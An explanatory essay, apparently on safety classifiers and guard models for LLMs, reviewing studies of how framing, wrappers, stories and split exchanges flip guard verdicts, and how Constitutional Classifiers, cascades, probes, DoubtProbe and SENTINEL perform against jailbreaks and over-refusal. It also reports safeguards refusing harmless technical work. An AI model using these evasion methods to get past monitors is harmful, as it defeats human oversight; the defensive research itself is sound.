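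A stricter threshold can block many more legitimate documents. Suppose 50,000 of the million exchanges are legitimate requests for technical documents, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 500. The operator lowers the threshold and catches five more harmful exchanges, but the false positive rate on documents rises to 3%. The classifier now blocks another 1,000 legitimate documents, or 200 for each additional harmful exchange it catches. An operator might accept this to stop instructions for a chemical weapon, but probably not to protect a furniture discount.

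If the operator keeps the old threshold, some harmful documents, likely the less obvious ones, will pass even though the classifier scored them higher than ordinary text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that when researchers loosened a filter's threshold, the system still answered few of the requests in AdvBench, but it answered many more of the harmful requests in XSTest, a set with less obvious cases. An assessor who tests a threshold only on bluntly worded requests will therefore overestimate how well it works on reframed ones.

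### Candidate causes of a low score

Harmless-looking context can lower a classifier's harm score for a page. If the classifier averages its token scores, a page with 990 tokens that score 0.05 and ten that score 0.9 gets about 0.06. A long API reference with one harmful entry could produce scores like these. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring positions instead, so a small harmful part still counts. However, a single odd token could then flag a whole page, so one of their designs averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

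In other cases the classifier lacks the context it needs. *GLiGuard* (2026) analyses the errors of a classifier that reads each prompt on its own. Some of the prompts the classifier missed were harmful only in light of an earlier conversation, such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe after reading the full dialogue. An output classifier has the same problem with the shop's settings page, and an exchange classifier has it to a lesser degree.

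A false claim of legitimate purpose can mislead a classifier as well as the model. Many claims of legitimate purpose are true, so it is reasonable to give them some weight. But they shouldn't outweigh the content, especially when the classifier is supposed to judge only whether an answer contains usable instructions.

Finally, the training data may contain too few technical formats. The evidence comes mostly from other kinds of unfamiliar text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models against the policies of particular professions. On one of its legal test sets, Llama Guard 2 flagged every harmless item, while the original Llama Guard flagged none. This gap suggests that neither model had learned to tell harmless from harmful in that field. It doesn't show whether training a classifier on more runbooks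 would help it judge them.

### Ten guard models on unfamiliar requests

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten public guard models on prompts from published collections and on 145 new ones. The new prompts often had a professional setting, such as business or research. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

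| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Correct, published prompts | Correct, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy and the largest drop. Young suggests that it may have learned the style of published tests, or seen their prompts in training, but notes that the data can't prove this. Across all the models, 87.3% of prompts with a business framing and 73.8% of those with a research framing got through. For JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly blunt requests, between 7.8% and 24.4% got through, depending on the category.

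These results fit the idea that a professional purpose lowers a classifier's score, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Young labelled 135 of the 145 new prompts as harmful, while the published collections included hundreds of harmless ones. A model that rarely flags anything will do worse on the new prompts even if its detection hasn't changed. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked only 21.8% of harmful prompts overall, so most of its 26-point drop probably comes from the higher share of harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to be explained this way.

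The labels are also a concern, because one of the new prompts that Young printed asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a classifier is arguably right to allow that question. Young also wrote the new prompts. The counts for the separate sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated total of 1,445. Above all, the business requests and the blunt requests asked for different things, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the framing.

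### The wrapper study

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by leaving the judged text unchanged. They took 300 harmful model replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench's public records and added a fixed passage, or wrapper, before or after each one. Six wrappers made harmful replies sound safer and three made refusals sound more dangerous, which gave 2,700 wrapped replies. A check confirmed that every original reply was still there, character for character, so any change in verdict had to come from the wrapper or the judge's own inconsistency.

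Five of the wrappers changed only the tone, for example by adding a disclaimer or a moral lecture. The other four added a claim, such as a preface that presented the material as part of a university course. All the judges saw the original request along with the reply.

One of the eight judges only searched for refusal phrases. Two used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different grading instructions. Three were general chat models (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5), and two were guard models of the kind that companies deploy (Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b).

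The flip rate counts only replies that a judge had first classified correctly. For harmful replies, it is

flip rate = (correct "unsafe" verdicts that become "safe") / (all correct "unsafe" verdicts)

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same text. Zhou and colleagues had most of the judges score the unwrapped replies three times and recorded how often the three verdicts differed. They call this rate the noise floor, and a flip rate below it can't be distinguished from noise. For Llama Guard 4 they could repeat only the wrapped replies, so its floor is an estimate.

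They also used the exact McNemar test, a paired test that compares how many verdicts moved in each direction. If a judge were merely inconsistent, its verdicts should move both ways. The educational preface moved 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and only one the other way, which is extremely unlikely to be chance. The result also easily passed the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence because testing each judge on nine wrappers gave nine opportunities for a fluke.

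The table shows each language model judge's highest flip rate on harmful replies.

| Judge | Highest flip rate | Wrapper | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9% | Token refusal | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | Token refusal | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | Educational preface | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | Educational preface, token refusal | 4.8% |
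| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | Ethical reflection | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | Token refusal | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | Several | 1.5% |

The wrappers rarely changed most judges' verdicts. The highest flip rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b across all nine wrappers, including those applied to refusals, was 1.2%, which is within its noise. DeepSeek's noise was greater than any of its flip rates, so its results are inconclusive. The two vulnerable judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, had different weaknesses. The educational preface flipped only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and the token refusal (a line declining the request, placed before the unchanged harmful reply) flipped 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's.

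Asking the same judge again would not have helped much. Llama Guard 4 made the same error on all three attempts for 11.9% of the replies with the educational preface. For GPT-4o-mini, taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Adding a different judge should help more, since the judges had different weaknesses.

Some wrappers had the opposite effect, causing judges to flag replies they had previously passed. With a closing moral lecture added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies it had missed, and with a disclaimer added, Claude caught ten. The judge that searched for phrases had classified 287 refusals correctly, but it marked all of them unsafe when a wrapper announced that the requested information would follow.

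Wrappers that added a claim flipped more verdicts than wrappers that changed only the tone. The rates were 6.2% versus 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric, and 5.3% versus 1.7% for Llama Guard 4.

Two people checked a sample of 145 items. They agreed that the wrappers had not changed the content, and the human labels confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. One checker was an author, and the independent one saw only 40 items. The replies came from four old models, and about 60% of the replies broke off mid-sentence. The general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized, so stronger models might do better. The two most effective wrappers each combined several elements, so the study doesn't show which words caused the flips.

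### Grading on content alone

The most practical result comes from the two GPT-4o-mini judges, which differed only in their instructions. The general rubric already included an instruction to grade content rather than tone, and a warning that a refusal followed by usable detail is still unsafe. The shorter content-only rubric required the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. With the shorter rubric, the flip rate for the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%, but a lecture after a refusal flipped slightly more correct verdicts (2.3% instead of 0.4%).

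A content-only rubric has to specify which content matters. If it covers only harmful procedures, the furniture shop's discount code will pass, because a code isn't a procedure. The shop would need to add internal values such as override codes to the rubric. Judges may also misapply a precise rubric. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a criterion under which text is unsafe only if it gives actionable procedural details. Some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. Under another criterion, based on sensitive wording, some models flagged inoffensive text.

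Changing the rubric may help dedicated guard models less, because they have learned a fixed definition of what is unsafe. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests this with a deliberately absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. Most judges followed the rule, but Llama Guard and Nemotron, another guard model, did much worse. Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 in its standard format without a rubric, so the tenfold improvement they report does not apply to it.

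Even irrelevant changes to a classifier's rubric can affect its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Company policies often contain such details, so an operator who pastes an official policy into a classifier's instructions may get more false alarms than expected. Removing these details and repeating the tests after every edit would be sensible.

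### Evidence that technical form does not hurt

Zhou and colleagues also broke down the two largest effects by subject. The token refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but none of its 17 on malware and hacking. The educational preface flipped 35% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on privacy and 33% on disinformation, but none of its 15 on malware and hacking. The researchers suggest both judges are most reliable when harmful content looks like code, because an added sentence blends in better with prose. If they are right, some technical forms may make harm easier to recognise.

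The sample is small, however. If GPT-4o-mini's overall flip rate of 19.9% applied equally to every subject, the chance of seeing no flips in 17 replies would be about 2%. For Llama Guard 4, the chance is about 14%, so its result could easily be luck. Comparing ten subjects also makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. Zero flips in 17 replies is compatible with a true flip rate as high as about 16%. Also, a reply about malware isn't necessarily written as code or documentation.

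Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of form more directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. Human annotators then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on at least 99% of answers in every style. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each of four judges missed.

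| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Stories caused the most trouble, leading three judges to miss more harmful answers and Llama Guard 3 to flag more harmless ones. Bullet points raised the accuracy of all four judges by one or two percentage points. This is weak evidence that lists help, but it doesn't suggest that they hurt. Eiras and colleagues also found that surrounding a harmful answer with unrelated harmless text could raise the miss rate much further for some judges.

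A runbook breaks a task into steps, like the lists, and usually has a formal tone, like the news reports. The formal tone raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from six to twelve of the 50 harmful answers but hardly affected the other three judges. Neither this study nor the wrapper study included an API reference, a runbook or a configuration file.

There is little evidence so far that technical form by itself misleads classifiers. There is much better evidence that some classifiers give too much weight to statements about purpose or to a line of refusal, and that some have trouble with stories. A false entry in a runbook's authorisation field, for example, could lower a classifier's score, but the same statement might work just as well in a letter.

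An assessor could separate the two explanations by writing the same harmful answers as prose, lists, runbooks and configuration files, each with and without a stated purpose, and comparing the flip rates with the classifier's noise floor. The sample would have to be much larger than 17. If none of 300 answers flipped, the assessor could be reasonably confident that the true rate was below about 1%.

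### Training for consistent verdicts

If wording affects a classifier, developers can train it to give texts with the same meaning the same score. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with six guard models, using scores from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it rated the first as safe and the second as unsafe.

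For each answer, a language model wrote paraphrases and then removed those it judged to have changed the meaning. The guard model scored the rest, and the researchers chose a single target score for the whole set. Training then reduced the average distance between the individual scores and the target:

L = (1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − t|

Here *n* is the number of paraphrases, *pᵢ* is the score of paraphrase *i* and *t* is the target.

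If the training target is a simple average of the paraphrases' scores, a few very high scores can pull the target for an unsafe answer towards "safe". Models trained this way became more consistent, but partly by rating more answers as safe, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose the target based on how the scores were skewed. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the others, they used the 25th percentile. If a few looked much less safe, they used the 75th, and if the scores were evenly spread, they used the 40th.

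This method reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58% and raised accuracy on a separate test by about 2.5% on average. Pinneri and Louizos then tried styles absent from training, including legalese, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. The results were mixed. For Granite Guardian 8B, the share of clearly unsafe answers with at least one paraphrase whose label flipped fell from 20.0% to 16.7%, but the share among clearly safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. They reported the unseen styles together, so the effect of legalese alone is unknown.

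The paraphrases were also imperfect. One pair matched a statement that people "should go back to their own country" with a formal version about returning to their "respective national jurisdictions". Before training, Llama Guard 3 gave the blunt version a safety score of 0.02 and the formal one 0.50. The formal wording may hide the same hostility, but it could also be a neutral statement of law, in which case the scores should differ.

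The training texts were mostly short statements related to hate speech, so a developer adapting the method to technical documents would need sets that present the same content as a chat answer, a runbook and a settings file. Human labels would also be useful, because the method rewards the guard model for judging every version the same way, even when that judgment is wrong. The sets should include plenty of harmless documents, or the guard model could learn to treat runbooks as suspicious. Even a small rise in false positives would block far more legitimate documents than harmful ones.

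## How reviewing the answer together with the request works

Even a classifier that judges every wording consistently can lack information it needs. The settings line `zone_3: 06:30, 12` means little on its own, but if the user asked for a greenhouse configuration file, it probably turns on the sprinklers for 12 minutes at 6:30. The meaning of a harmful answer in technical form can also depend on the request. Anthropic's engineers first checked the request and the answer separately, later combined the checks, and published test results for each version.

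### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The system that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 checked the request with one classifier and the answer with another. To make the classifiers respond to content more than phrasing, the researchers translated and paraphrased the training examples and varied the system prompts. The variations they list do not include technical formats, though they withheld some details for security.

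The output classifier learned its running estimate of harm by minimising this loss:

L = λ · N + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

The sum runs over every position *t* in the answer. The label *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and *pₜ* is the classifier's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the penalty for a poor estimate, equal to −log(pₜ) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. *N* is a penalty for predicting the next token badly, which discourages overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight.

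Every position in the sum has equal weight. A harmful runbook may open with a harmless page about its purpose and scope, and this loss penalises the classifier for giving that page a low score.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most anyone got in one attempt was six answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's.

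The prototype refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers and tested them automatically. The new system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more compute. Only the prototype went through the thousands of hours of human testing.

In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found a general weakness in separate checks. Parts of an exchange can look harmless when a classifier reads each one alone. Exploiting this weakness made the guarded model less accurate. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

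### Checking the exchange as it develops

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone and can block it before the model answers. As the model writes, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far. The system stores the classifier's intermediate results for earlier text, so the classifier does not have to reprocess that text with every batch.

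The researchers found that their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier and now had to read every answer too, so the system used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

Reading the request and answer together helps the classifier judge documents whose headings or labels only make sense in light of the request. The classifier still lacks information that appears in neither, such as the furniture shop's ban on revealing its override code. It also can't retract text the customer has already read, so an operator who wants to prevent customers from seeing prohibited text has to hold back at least part of the answer until the check is complete.

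### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which determines whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because flagging an exchange does not by itself block it.

The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

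1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that, or about 77%, because it reads everything. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier it replaced. Much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated large classifier was already about three times cheaper without a cascade.

If the small classifier in a cascade passes a harmful exchange, the large one never receives it, however easily it would have recognised the harm. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of examples from their earlier attack tests. An assessor should measure the small classifier's misses separately, because testing the large classifier alone will not reveal them.

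### How the probe scores an answer

Most of the remaining cost came from running a separate language model on all traffic. The final version replaces that model with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations (the numbers it produces internally) at each token:

zₜ = u · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t* from all the model's layers, *u* is a list of weights the probe learned in training, and *b* is a learned constant. The second formula converts the result *zₜ*, a logit, into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

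To keep a single odd token from cutting off an answer, the researchers averaged the logits over the latest *M* tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Averaging logits over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 10. Alone, that one token would score more than 0.999, but the average logit is −3.1, which gives a score of 0.04. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

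Smoothing suits long procedures, where the evidence of harm continues for many tokens, better than it suits a short secret. If the furniture shop's discount code took up five tokens with logits of 3, and the eleven tokens around it had logits of −4, the average would be −1.8 and the score only 0.14. This assumes that the probe detects the code, and there is no reason to expect that from a probe trained on weapons-related content.

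The researchers also changed the loss so that positions no longer count equally:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The function *σ* converts a logit into a score, as in the formula for *pₜ*. The weight *wₜ* is larger at positions where the probe's logit for harm is higher. The sum in its denominator runs over all positions *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ* sets how much more weight the highest logits get. When *τ* is very large, all positions count equally, and when it is near zero, only the position with the highest logit counts. The researchers set *τ* to 1.

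For example, a harmful runbook might have 100 introductory tokens with averaged logits of −4 and ten tokens of dangerous detail with averaged logits of 3. With equal weights, the introduction would make up 91% of the loss, and training would push the probe to treat ordinary introductory text as suspicious, even though harmful and harmless technical documents often begin in the same way. With the new weights, the introduction counts for less than 1%. The same formula also penalizes false alarms heavily, because a confident "harmful" score anywhere in a harmless document receives a large weight.

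On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests it would be poorly suited to making the final decision on technical documents.

### The combined score

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines their logits:

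z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks for a laboratory safety sheet. The probe gives the answer a logit of 2 (a score of 0.88), and the classifier gives it −3 (a score of 0.05). The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a score of 0.44. The classifier's low score outweighs the probe's high one, so the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.5.

Combining the probe with the classifier works because they make different errors. In the attack tests, their rankings of exchanges were less alike than those of the cascade's two classifiers. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same data they reported results on, which makes the results slightly optimistic, although equal weights did nearly as well.

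They ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the combined score flagged 0.05%. Of 1,000,000 exchanges, that is:

- Sent on by the probe: 1,000,000 × 0.055 = 55,000
- Blocked by the combined score: 1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500
- Escalated but then released: 55,000 − 500 = 54,500

More than 99% of escalated exchanges therefore reach the user. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many of the blocked exchanges were harmful, and when harmful exchanges are rare, many blocks are likely to be false alarms. The blocks are probably spread unevenly across subjects. If 50,000 of the million exchanges were about chemistry or biology and all 500 blocks were among them, the refusal rate for those subjects would be 1%, twenty times the average.

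### What the attack tests found

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack all four designs. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report the rates without margins of error, so the last column of this table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals.

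| System | Guarded model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | about 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

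A Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages compatible with a small count. For the two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier, that range is 0.24 to 7.22. If the true average were 0.24, the chance of finding two or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 7.22, the chance of finding two or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 226,000 queries gives the interval in the table.

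All four intervals overlap, so the counts do not establish a ranking, though overlap does not prove that the systems are equally strong. A direct comparison between the oldest and newest systems is also inconclusive. If these two were equally vulnerable, the newest would account for about three of their 14 vulnerabilities on average, given its share of the queries, and for one or none about 15% of the time by chance.

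Pooling the three systems that read the request and answer together makes the evidence for this approach somewhat stronger. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in these systems over 993,000 queries. If the systems were no better than separate classifiers, the probability of a result at least this good would be about 4.5%. But this calculation treats each discovery as independent, and a skilled tester who finds one weakness may quickly find several related ones, so the true uncertainty is larger.

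The tests also used different guarded models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. Better-informed testers should find more weaknesses, so the comparison may be unfair to the newer systems.

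Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none for the cascade or the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using considerable effort and automated tools. A paid test therefore cannot show that a system has no universal jailbreaks, even if testers find none. The researchers mention no such outside result for the final system, which received an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

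The differences in cost are much clearer:

| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Comparing the final refusal rate with the first system's 0.38% overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the cascade, although the systems guarded different models and so received different traffic. The strongest reason to adopt the final system is that it uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, with no sign of weaker protection.

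The target questions and the rules used to train the classifiers all concerned CBRN weapons. The results do not show how well the same design would work for cyberattacks or credentials. The researchers also did not compare requests written as documentation with ordinary ones.

### DoubtProbe: rebuilding the request

Another way to deal with scattered information is to test whether a request keeps its important content when simplified. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this while the system holds back the answer. A language model first turns the request into a structured outline of its parts. A second call to a language model writes a new request from the outline alone. A third compares the original, the outline and the new request, and blocks the original if important content has disappeared or become vague.

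The reasoning is that text written from the outline alone cannot reliably recover information the outline omits. If two requests differ in an important way but produce the same outline, that text cannot preserve the difference for both. An ordinary recipe request should come through almost unchanged, while a request that hides its purpose in an unusual structure may lose part of its content.

A separate audit checks the original request for harmful meaning. The system blocks the request if either check fails. The guarded model can write its answer while the checks run, but the user receives it only after both pass. This prevents the user from seeing the start of a harmful answer, but it also delays harmless answers. DoubtProbe never examines the answer, so it cannot detect a harmful detail that the model adds when responding to an innocent request.

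With the open model Qwen2.5-72B, DoubtProbe reduced the average success rate over nine sets of attacks from 23.7% to 3.3%. It wrongly refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. The headline figures include a 10% attack success rate on the public test JailbreakBench, but no set from that test exceeds 4.9% in the detailed results.

The two checks caught different attacks. The table gives attack success rates for two of the sets.

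| Version | Code-like requests | Role-play in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.2% | 42.8% |
| Rebuilding only | 0.4% | 42.3% |
| Direct audit only | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| Both | 0.1% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding worked very well on code-like requests and hardly at all on role-play. The code-like requests in the test had an artificial structure that hid their purpose, while a request for a runbook is usually coherent, so DoubtProbe may not be as good at detecting documentation-style disguise. The furniture shop customer's request for a reference page on discount settings would produce an accurate outline and an accurate copy, so there would be no mismatch to detect. Only the direct audit could stop such a request, and it would have the same difficulty as any other input check.

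Long, legitimate configuration files could cause the opposite error, because an outline may drop settings that the comparison then treats as missing. Yin and colleagues did not test this. In their tests, three automated attackers that adapted to the defence succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals, so the tests with fixed attacks overstate the protection.

DoubtProbe increased response time by only 5% in a small test with one request at a time. The increase can be this small because the checks run while the model writes. But the 5% figure does not measure compute, and making four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model on every request would use a lot of it. An operator would probably want to reserve these calls for requests escalated by a check that uses less compute.

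### Matching the request's intention to the answer

An answer usually reflects what the user really wanted, even if the request surrounds it with irrelevant text. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a system called SENTINEL, which looks for passages in the request and the answer that have similar meanings, discards much of the rest, and checks the remaining text for harm.

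It divides both texts into short overlapping groups of tokens, called windows, and represents each window by the average of the model's activations. It then chooses weights for the windows by minimising

pᵀD₁₂q − α · (pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

The lists *p* and *q* contain the weights for the request windows and the answer windows, and each list adds up to 1. *D₁₂* contains the squared distances in meaning between request windows and answer windows. *D₁₁* and *D₂₂* contain the distances within the request and within the answer. The first term is small when the weights favour passages that match across the two texts. The subtracted part rewards variety, which prevents all the weight from going to one matching phrase. The parameter *α* sets how much the subtracted part counts.

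SENTINEL then produces several shortened versions of the exchange, keeping only tokens with enough weight. It measures how strongly each version activates a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless text. If the average activation across these versions is too high, the system stops the answer and adds a refusal. The check runs at intervals while the model generates the answer.

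Matching the answer to the request could help detect a few harmful lines in a long runbook. It would tend to give little weight to standard headings and notices that have no counterpart in the request, making the requested procedure easier to recognise. But it can only emphasise what is already in the text. The furniture shop's request and answer are both about discount settings, which a general refusal direction would not be expected to mark as harmful.

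Chen and colleagues tested SENTINEL on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Seven kinds of attack succeeded 0% to 7.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% to 90.3% without a defence. When an attacker had full access to one of the models and tried to disrupt the matching, success rates stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%. Attacks that hid the intention well tended to produce irrelevant answers.

False alarms are the main difficulty. The researchers set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score for harmless requests, which should let through about 97.5% of them. With SENTINEL, the models wrongly refused between 1.6% and 3.1% of ordinary requests, roughly as expected. They refused between 20.8% and 34.0% of OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with between 1.7% and 15.8% without SENTINEL. Much legitimate security and laboratory documentation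 resembles the OR-Bench requests more than the ordinary ones, so an operator would have to set the threshold using such documents.

SENTINEL also needs access to the guarded model's activations. A company that rents a model through an API usually lacks that access, though it could still use a separate exchange classifier or DoubtProbe.

### Deployed classifiers and cybersecurity documents

These methods are harder to apply to cybersecurity than to CBRN weapons because attack and defence overlap. A plan for protecting an application lists its weak points, and an incident runbook may describe how an intruder got in. Anthropic's recent models show how difficult it is to distinguish such documents from requests for help with an attack.

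Anthropic monitored cyber misuse of Claude Mythos Preview with probe classifiers similar to Constitutional Classifiers and limited access to approved partners, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the model's system card (a developer's safety report). Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that also covered cybersecurity. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as admitting that these safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes reacted to harmless requests.

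The model then faced US export controls after someone discovered a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known attack, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

Anthropic's next release made it easier to measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with Fable having extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Differences in their test scores should therefore come mainly from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line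 work, because its cyber safeguards reacted to tasks with no cybersecurity content. Such work often involves commands and configuration files, so the classifiers may have been reacting partly to technical form, but the overall score is not enough to confirm this.

Two reported cases are closer to the documentation problem. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes how Fable 5.1's classifier treated a simple request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable had set up the account itself. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for an application-hardening plan, a standard defensive document, also triggered the safeguard. These are single cases from news sites, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

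Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the November release as one model with two levels of protection, with Mythos available only to approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing attack code, and most biology research. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

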